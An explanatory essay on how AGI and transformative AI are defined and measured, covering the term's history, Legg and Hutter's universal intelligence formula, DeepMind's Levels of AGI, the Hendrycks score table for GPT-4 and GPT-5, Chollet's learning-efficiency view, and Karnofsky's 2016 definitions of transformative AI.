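# Artificial General Intelligence and Transformative AI: The Dispute over Definitions in Debates on Existential Risk

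## The terms and the people who use them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Both terms are common in the debate over whether AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AGI in particular has many definitions. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists several and then defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

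The choice of definition matters because companies raise money to build AGI, forecasters publish predictions of when it will arrive, and donors decide how fast to spend based partly on those predictions.

### Existential risk and timelines

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A future in which people survive indefinitely under machines they can never overrule would also count, if it ruled out most of what humanity might have become. Concern about AI predates chatbots. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2018) named three research institutes and several wealthy donors, including Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who already considered AI one of the most important issues facing humanity. In 2023 prominent academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by METR, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside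 pandemics and nuclear war.

In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated kind of AI will exist, given as probabilities by date. The probabilities are meaningless unless the kind of AI is specified. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, and by AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* gives his working definition as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Both men could be right because they define AGI differently, and an average of their answers would not be a forecast for either kind of system.

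By contrast, Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* put the chance of AI that can automate AI research and development before 2029 at about 25%. Todd suggests that this will have happened when a project's progress would slow down more if it stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers. Restating a vague concept in this way, as something observers could agree has or has not happened, is called operationalisation.

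People also forecast the arrival of superintelligence and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In its surveys of AI researchers, the group AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

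Superintelligence is an older idea than AGI. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1964 described a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Superintelligence is also the idea people most often confuse with AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on future warfare from Marine Corps University, treats the two as synonyms. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or something about souls and consciousness.

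### Where "AGI" came from

Ben Goertzel did more than any other researcher to spread the term "artificial general intelligence", and the earliest use he has found is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would each destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared whether they could replace people in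 jobs from organising a mine to flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, because human labour and fatigue had always limited how fast a country could arm.

The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, when someone pointed it out to him. But Peter Voss, another contributor, recalls that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together, according to *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019).

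*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), posted on 22 August 2002, is better evidence of the timing than either person's memory. It already uses the abbreviation "AGI" and describes itself as a chapter of a forthcoming book, *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The new term was therefore in the subtitle while the main title was still *Real AI*. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while the account of Voss's story dates it to 2007. The later date probably explains why Todd says the term appeared "around 2007", at least five years after the group began using it and ten years after Gubrud did.

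The book's editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, wanted a term to contrast with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess, medical diagnosis or driving. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they wrote that most of the field worked on such programs. Goertzel disliked the existing alternative, "strong AI", because it implied that everyone else's work was "weak" and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He conceded that "general" was also imperfect, because no real intelligence is good at everything.

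Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that the term "artificial general intelligence" was an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects like the chess computer Deep Blue. Some researchers still took the contrast with narrow AI as an insult. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, called the term "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those with a serious aim and those without. She also points out that some of the narrow work, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

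Even the founding texts define AGI differently. Gubrud's definition does not require consciousness, whereas Pennachin and Goertzel, in a passage that Globaia quotes, described software that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

The term passed from this small circle to companies. A profile of Hassabis carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes him on a stage in San Francisco in August 2010, hesitating before he said he would talk about approaches to building "AGI". OpenAI's launch statement of December 2015 still uses the term "human-level AI" in the lines quoted in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses and defines AGI, and according to METR, several companies now say they intend to build it.

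The machines Gubrud described ran mines and factories, but later definitions of AGI often left out physical work. Mitchell told Scientific American that once it was obvious that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that the definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever is trying to build AGI, and it notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". A self-serving definition can still be clear, so this criticism does not show that any particular definition is wrong. Zuckerberg's remark does suggest that a company can pursue AGI without a clear definition of it.

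### Three kinds of definition

The definitions in use fall into three kinds, according to what an observer would have to check.

Under an ability-based definition, a system qualifies by what it can do or learn. Todd quotes an example from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks: AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system can meet this definition even if nobody employs it.

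Work-based definitions depend on what share of paid or valuable work a system can take over, and at what cost. The best-known is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd reads this as a hiring test, which a system passes if an employer would prefer it to a person for almost any job.

Impact-based definitions classify AI by its effects on the world, regardless of how it works internally or performs on tests. METR cites a proposal from Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, that AGI should mean the world economy growing at 10% a year. Transformative AI is also defined by its impact.

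Definitions often mix these kinds. Gubrud's second condition concerns ability and his third concerns work. He saw no reason to choose between them, presumably because he expected a machine that met one to meet the other.

### Jagged capabilities

That expectation has failed. Current AI systems have jagged capabilities, meaning that a single system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. In Todd's examples from early 2026, models could use more languages than any human and did coding tasks that take several hours at expert level. The same models did worse than almost anyone at managing a job that lasted more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine while a customer tried to scam them. Todd also reports a 2025 comparison of AI with people by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty colleagues,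 which covered ten cognitive capabilities and set human level at 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%. It was near human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing.

Lists of weaknesses go out of date quickly, and some weaknesses turn out to lie in the software around a model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the standard set-up of a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Still, few people expect the unevenness to vanish soon. R&D World reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said earlier that year that AGI itself would arrive "in a way that is still going to be jagged", with a floor high enough to cover almost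 any intellectual task done on a computer. Goertzel's impression after using Astra, as he told Musser, was that it did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Psychologists dispute the reason, but this correlation makes an exam informative about a person. If machine abilities were correlated in the same way, AI would meet the three kinds of definition at nearly the same time. A machine that could think like a person could do a person's job, and enough such machines would transform the economy. With a jagged system, one ability does not reliably imply the others. Mitchell points out that a machine's high exam score does not mean it can do what a human with that score could do.

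Each kind of definition depends on a different part of the system's profile. An ability-based definition that demands "nearly all" tasks depends on the weakest abilities, because a few persistent failures are enough to keep a system from meeting it. An impact-based definition can depend on the strongest abilities alone. Todd gives the example of AIs that are superb at scientific research but cannot do most other jobs. They could be transformative without being general. A work-based definition depends on which tasks people are paid to do and on what the system costs. A system that matched a human accountant but cost ten times the salary would replace hardly anyone.

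### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, on causes from malaria to farm animals, and had "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security, starting in 2015.

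That last claim is the organisation's own, but its current size as a funder is easy to check. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which counts the grants somewhat differently, puts the 2025 figure at about $400 million. The next largest funder in its table, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million.

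When one donor supplies so much of a field's money, its vocabulary shapes the questions that other people work on. Coefficient's fund for this work is called Navigating Transformative AI, and one of its teams plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. Its grantees include Epoch AI, which tracks the trajectory of AI and recently received a $68 million renewal. Researchers who hope for such grants have more reason to ask when AI will transform society than when it will match a human mind. This is an inference from incentives, and it has limits. The term "transformative AI" has barely reached the public. Todd notes that almost all search traffic is for "AI" and "AGI". The funder doesn't always keep to its own term either. The same post on scaling up moves from "transformative AI" to "short timelines to powerful AI" and defines neither.

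This raises three questions. Why do definitions of AGI differ, and how much do the differences depend on what each group needs the term for? How does transformative AI differ from AGI, if a system could be one without being the other? Does loose use of the two terms distort timelines, so that people who seem to disagree about a date are partly forecasting different events?

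## AGI defined by what a system can do or learn

Ability-based definitions of AGI differ over whether a machine qualifies by doing tasks or by learning to do new ones. This split is older than the term AGI, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces it to two founders of the field, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. In 1968 Minsky defined AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. McCarthy, as a later writer paraphrased him, defined it as making machines do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". A program that can only play chess would meet Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's.

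Since 2007, several groups have tried to define AGI precisely enough to measure it, either by what a system can do or by what it can learn. They chose different tasks, compared machines with different groups of people, and combined the results in different ways, so a machine can be close to AGI by one measure and far from it by another.

### Success in every computable environment

The most general measure comes from Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel. They condensed about 70 published definitions of intelligence into one sentence, which Chollet quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wrote the idea as a formula:

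Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent, π, can be a program or a person pressing buttons. Formally, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that uses the same history to assign probabilities to the agent's next observation and reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent keeps them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one head works well with fair coins, but if the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

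V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they don't have to choose how heavily to discount distant rewards. E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

E is infinite, so the environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight each one by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that generates a description of it on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with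 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The weighted total, Υ(π), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Examiners expect people to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that produces the same four numbers followed by 58. Because simple environments carry more weight, an agent that favors simple explanations does well on average.

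A specialized system such as the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter show that even a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

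Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program for each environment. Finding it means ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value as the computation continues, but no step yields a final answer. Any practical test has to use a finite sample of environments.

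Legg and Hutter accept this drawback and defend it by comparison with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no exploitable regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Likewise, if AGI were defined by a fixed list of exams, someone could build a system that passed them all without being generally intelligent.

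The measure still depends on the choice of reference computer. Changing it alters K by at most a constant, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents, and Legg and Hutter concede that they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The measure uses the razor to weight environments, so someone who doubts that simple environments deserve most of the weight has no reason to accept the ranking.

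A more basic limitation of the formula as a definition of AGI is that it sets no score for human-level intelligence. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score. They suggested that a person might not score high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing human senses. Researchers could in principle use the formula to rank two machines, but not to determine when AGI had arrived.

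### Percentiles of skilled adults

Legg later worked with Meredith Ringel Morris and other colleagues at Google DeepMind on a scheme that defines every level by comparison with human performance. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) rates AI on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

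On the performance axis, the "Emerging" level is just below "Competent". A Competent system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On the generality axis, a system is either narrow or general. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow. They rated ChatGPT and its rivals of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" because those systems were Competent at tasks such as short essays and simple coding but not at most others, including mathematics. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, reports that systems from about 2024 were still at that level under the same scheme.

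The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For a test of English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. Without this restriction, a program that translated Hungarian badly would beat nearly everyone in a random sample, because most adults cannot translate Hungarian at all, but it might be near the bottom among people who know the language. The restriction also makes the standard change from task to task. A Competent AGI would have to match the typical chemist at chemistry and the typical bookkeeper at bookkeeping, and no single person could do that across most cognitive tasks.

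Morris and colleagues' scheme requires a given level of performance on "most" cognitive tasks, but they did not settle which tasks count or how many a system must pass. In a footnote, they say they expect the eventual requirement to be a very high percentage, though probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite failing at some things. They also write that a tester can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A system that passed 950 of 1,000 tasks would therefore satisfy "most", but could still be ruled out if people can typically do the 50 tasks it failed.

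They also left open whether some abilities, such as learning new skills, should be required. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too coarse because generality comes in degrees. They proposed five levels based on the number and variety of tasks that a system masters.

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, 2026), replaced the open-ended list of tasks with a list of mental faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Testers would give private tasks for each faculty to both the AI and a large group of people,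 then report the percentage of people the AI outperforms on each faculty.

The comparison group also changed, from skilled adults to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school diploma. This standard is much easier to meet on specialised work, because few people with a diploma can draft a contract or read an X-ray.

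The new scheme is stricter in another respect. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. One profile they consider important is a score above the human median in all ten. Fewer than half of the people in the sample would have this profile, since a person who is above the median in reasoning may be below it in attention.

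They published profiles only for hypothetical systems. Good tests did not yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the better existing tests were public, so the answers might have been in a model's training data.

### Ten domains at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), by a large group organised around the Center for AI Safety, requires an AGI to have at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and to be at least as good at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores. The group has published scores for real systems, including the 57% for GPT-5 that Todd reports.

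*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as arranging abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, had listed sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and derived ten domains from the rest.

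Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100, divided among narrower abilities, and a score of 100% means AGI. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding what other people believe are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. GPT-5 earned 7 of these 10 points. It lost 2 on induction and the single point for adaptation, which tests whether a system can work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. A person can grade the answers by hand.

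| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not process. None came from storing new memories, a domain in which both models scored zero. A typical task in that domain is to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two models, so its published scores did not cover later systems.

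The most obvious weakness is the equal weighting, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit is one of many possible choices. Based on the published figures, GPT-5's score would be 68% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total and the other seven domains shared the rest equally. It would be 48% if the three memory domains made up half instead.

How the domains are divided also affects how much each ability counts toward the total. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count storage and retrieval as two domains. Merging them, which would leave nine equally weighted domains, would raise GPT-5's score to 61% with the same answers. Either division is defensible, which is a reason to distrust small differences between total scores.

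*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the score's proponents chose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains, which memory conditions to allow and how to combine the results. They also did not state whether it is enough for a system to succeed when a person prompts it. The paper grants that the domains themselves have a firm basis, because they come from a theory that the proponents cannot revise to suit themselves.

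The total also differs from what psychologists call general intelligence, a factor they infer from how scores rise and fall together across many people. Adding up one machine's scores cannot reveal such a pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" largely without reference to the literature on human tests, which already defines the term.

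Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the most serious problem with the total score, which is that a system could score 90% with nothing for long-term memory storage and so have a form of amnesia that severely limited its abilities. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, a comparison that fits poorly with a score that adds the parts together. They therefore recommend reporting all ten results along with the total.

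### Learning from little experience

Chollet objects to any definition based on a list of skills, however well chosen. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn something else. A chess program's skill isn't evidence of such an ability, because its designers may have written the skill into it or trained it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. In Chollet's terms, they can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He concludes that a single task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to learn new skills across a broad range.

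Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Measuring it means accounting for the scope of the tasks, the system's initial knowledge (its "priors"), the amount of experience it received, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. Suppose two programs with the same priors reach the same standard at a new game, one after a thousand rounds and the other after ten million. A test of skill would rank them equally, but by his definition the first is far more intelligent.

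To measure this, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. He designed them to need only knowledge close to what people have innately, so that a machine with a huge store of knowledge would have no advantage over a person without one. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the same kind of puzzle as part of on-the-spot reasoning, so the ability Chollet considers to be intelligence itself counts for at most 10 of the 100 points in their score.

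Chollet's argument also rules out definitions based on work, such as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". A job consists of tasks that engineers can study in advance. With enough examples of every existing occupation, a company could in principle build a system that did them all but could not learn a new one without more training. Chollet would attribute that system's intelligence to its engineers. He makes the same distinction about chess programs, where he thinks people confuse the researchers' intelligence with the product of their research.

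But he concedes that performance on a task is a good measure if doing that task as specified is all anyone wants from the system. An employer who wants invoices processed has no reason to care how much data the system needed to learn the job. Chollet's definition suits people who want to know how a machine will cope with situations its makers did not foresee.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. An experienced doctor who learns slowly but has excellent judgement seems intelligent in a way the definition omits. Efficiency is also hard to measure in practice, because an examiner has to know what experience a system has had, and outsiders often cannot find out what a company trained its model on.

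### A system that forgets

Suppose a system gets full marks in nine of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues test and zero in the other, long-term memory storage. It knows more than any professor, reasons as well as a well-educated adult, and can keep several books in view during a conversation. But it retains nothing after the conversation ends, so its knowledge stays the same as on the day it was released.

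A system that scores 90% in total but zero in one domain is not an AGI, because AGI requires 100%. A reader who saw only the total might think the system was nearly an AGI. If the overall score were the lowest domain score instead of the sum, the system would score zero, as GPT-4 would.

Under the Levels of AGI, whether the system qualifies depends on the list of tasks. If most of the tasks fit into one conversation, as essays, proofs, diagnoses and short programs do, the system could match the typical skilled adult on most of them and qualify as a Competent AGI. If many of the tasks last for weeks, such as running a project or getting to know a client, the system fails. It also fails if testers require lasting learning or treat several ordinary failures as disqualifying.

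The later DeepMind scheme could miss the defect, even though memory is one of its ten faculties and a weakness in any of them counts. Burnell and colleagues include knowledge of the world under memory, alongside recall of particular events and remembering to do things later. They mention that the simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of all its tasks. With that method, the system's enormous store of facts could raise its memory score enough to hide its inability to remember what happened yesterday.

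Legg and Hutter's formula would give the system a score but would not determine whether it is an AGI. The system would lose reward in every environment where success depended on something that happened before the current conversation. Legg and Hutter describe a simpler case, in which an agent that cannot connect its present action with its previous one never discovers that it could earn rewards by alternating between two moves. The system's knowledge of law and medicine would add little to its score, because that knowledge is useful only in environments that resemble human society, which take long programs to describe and therefore have very small weights.

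Chollet would disregard the system's stored knowledge, since it came from data its makers supplied, and ask how quickly the system learns something new. The answer depends on how long the test lasts. If the system and a person each need ten examples to learn an unfamiliar card game, they would score the same on a test lasting one afternoon. But if the system forgets the game every night, it will need 300 examples over 30 days of play, while the person will still need only ten.

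Changing the comparison group would affect the results most for expert skills, which are the system's strength, and hardly at all for memory, the basic ability it lacks. The system might draft contracts better than 99% of adults with a secondary education but only 40% of practising lawyers. It would do worse than both groups at remembering the previous day, because nearly everyone can do that.

An AI system can pass some memory tests by writing what it has learned in a file and reading that file at the start of each conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. Their own examples are long context windows, which let a model keep large amounts of text in view in place of lasting memory, and search tools that compensate for unreliable recall. They argue that such substitutes require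 a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

Burnell and colleagues would test the system with tools such as its notebook, since that is how people would use it. They acknowledge that this awkwardly implies a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a calculator made its owner more intelligent. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools. They also warn that a test of historical knowledge stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet.

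The dispute has practical consequences because GPT-6 Astra's score on unfamiliar environments depended heavily on the adapter around it. If the task is remembering a shopping list, it is fair to compare a system that forgets with a person who has a notebook. A month in a new job would be a harder test, because the person also remembers much that nobody wrote down.

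## What Open Philanthropy means by transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, needed a definition that would help him decide where to give money, whereas most of the researchers who defined AGI by ability wanted to measure machine intelligence. In May 2016, when Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, Karnofsky (2016) explained which kind of AI he had in mind in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

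Karnofsky began by asking how many people AI could affect and how deeply, as Open Philanthropy did for every cause. In US policy, its staff had discussed changes that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he thought it appropriate to ask whether the impact could match the most significant developments in history, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He believed that both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation, and that both came largely from new technologies and ideas produced by human intelligence. If machines could supply such ideas, another transition of that size might follow.

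He cared about the size of the effect, so he set aside whether a machine would be conscious, have emotions or think like a person.

### The two definitions of 2016

Karnofsky's definition #1 is a rough sketch. It covers any AI that sets off a change in society "comparable to (or more significant than)" the one that followed the invention of farming or the rise of industry. He thought this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition #2, which AI satisfies if it meets any one of three conditions:

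- AI systems can do everything that human scientists would have to do, without human help, to develop a technology (or set of technologies) that people eventually credit as the most significant driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can do the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide, or for over 50% of total world wages, or both. They can do them without human help and at a cost in the same range as employing people.
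- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes advanced enough to be the most significant driver of such a transition itself.

In the condition about scientists, "without human help" describes what the systems could do, though Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working alongside them to make faster progress. He included the phrase to distinguish these systems from the AI of 2016, which could not do substantial research alone. The condition about surveillance and weapons covers technology that itself runs on AI. If an AI invented a very cheap source of energy, the power stations would not need to contain any AI, so the invention would fall under the condition about scientists.

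The condition about jobs and wages refers to the work people did in 2016, so the threshold stays fixed as the economy changes. If it referred to current work, people who lost their jobs to machines might move into new ones, and machines might never be able to do most of the jobs that existed at any given time.

A system can also meet the threshold for jobs without meeting the one for wages, or the reverse. In a world with eight farmhands who earn $2,000 a year each and two engineers who earn $40,000 each, robots that replaced the farmhands would do 80% of the jobs but account for only 17% of the wages. The other 83% of wages would go to the engineers, whom software might replace instead. Either replacement would satisfy Karnofsky's condition, so a system that works only at a computer could qualify even if most of the world's workers did manual labour.

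### Where the definitions come apart

*Transformative AI*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, draws a common contrast between "AGI" and "superintelligence", which refer to what a system can do, and "transformative AI", which refers to its effects. The contrast fits definition #1 well, but definition #2 mixes the two. Its condition about jobs and wages is based on the work a system can do, so a system could meet it as soon as engineers finished building it, whatever society then did with the system. The other two conditions also require a transition to happen, which people could confirm only with hindsight.

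Karnofsky acknowledged that definition #2 was "far from precise" and that neither definition strictly implied the other, though he thought anything that met definition #2 would quite likely meet definition #1. He wanted definition #2, the more detailed version, to help people imagine how they would judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived. It only partly operationalises the term, because two careful people could apply it to the same events and disagree about whether a transition was comparable to the industrial revolution.

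A system can meet one definition and fail the other. Suppose an AI could do most of the jobs that existed in 2016 at a cost similar to that of human workers, but every government banned it. Its abilities would meet definition #2, but it would fail definition #1 because nothing had changed.

Suppose an AI read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments, while human technicians ran the experiments. If the discoveries set off a new industrial revolution, the AI would meet definition #1. Under a strict reading it would fail definition #2, because it could not do all the work of the scientists, could not do most jobs, and need not have produced technology centred on AI. Yet Karnofsky's first example of a transformative system without general abilities is an AI of this kind. His detailed wording is therefore narrower than his intention, although he left room for judgement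 and would presumably have counted this AI as transformative.

### Why he wanted a broader term than AGI

Karnofsky compared his term with three existing ones. He took his definition of AGI from Wikipedia, which at the time described a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. (The common definition that METR gives is a little easier to meet, since it requires human-level capabilities only across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.) For superintelligence, he used Bostrom's definition. He took high-level machine intelligence to mean a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower standard than the AI Impacts surveys use for the same term.

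He meant "transformative AI" to be generally less restrictive than any of these, because a system might change the world by outperforming people in only a few areas. One reason was that such a system's benefits and risks could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. In a companion post for Open Philanthropy, he described how AI might speed up the development of an enormously powerful technology, which authoritarians or terrorists could then use. The AI in this scenario might be good at only one branch of engineering. He considered the potential damage nearly limitless and thought some of it might be permanent.

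Karnofsky also worried about accidents, in which a highly capable autonomous system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly. But he thought a global catastrophe of this sort made sense only for certain kinds of AI, not for everything he would call transformative. Because the term is so broad, a donor who wants to prevent accidents has to know more about a system than that it would be transformative.

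His other reason was that the broad definition affected his forecast. There were many possible paths to transformative AI, and some did not require machines to replicate most of what a human brain does. Each additional path can only raise the total probability. For example, if AGI had an 8% chance of arriving within some period, and a narrower system had an independent 4% chance of transforming the world in that period, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 12%.

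### At least 10% by 2036

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. He did not say when he thought transformative AI was most likely, and in a companion post he called it "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". He chose a 20-year window because philanthropy often works by helping organisations and fields of research to grow, which is slow. He therefore thought that something that might happen within 20 years was urgent for a philanthropist.

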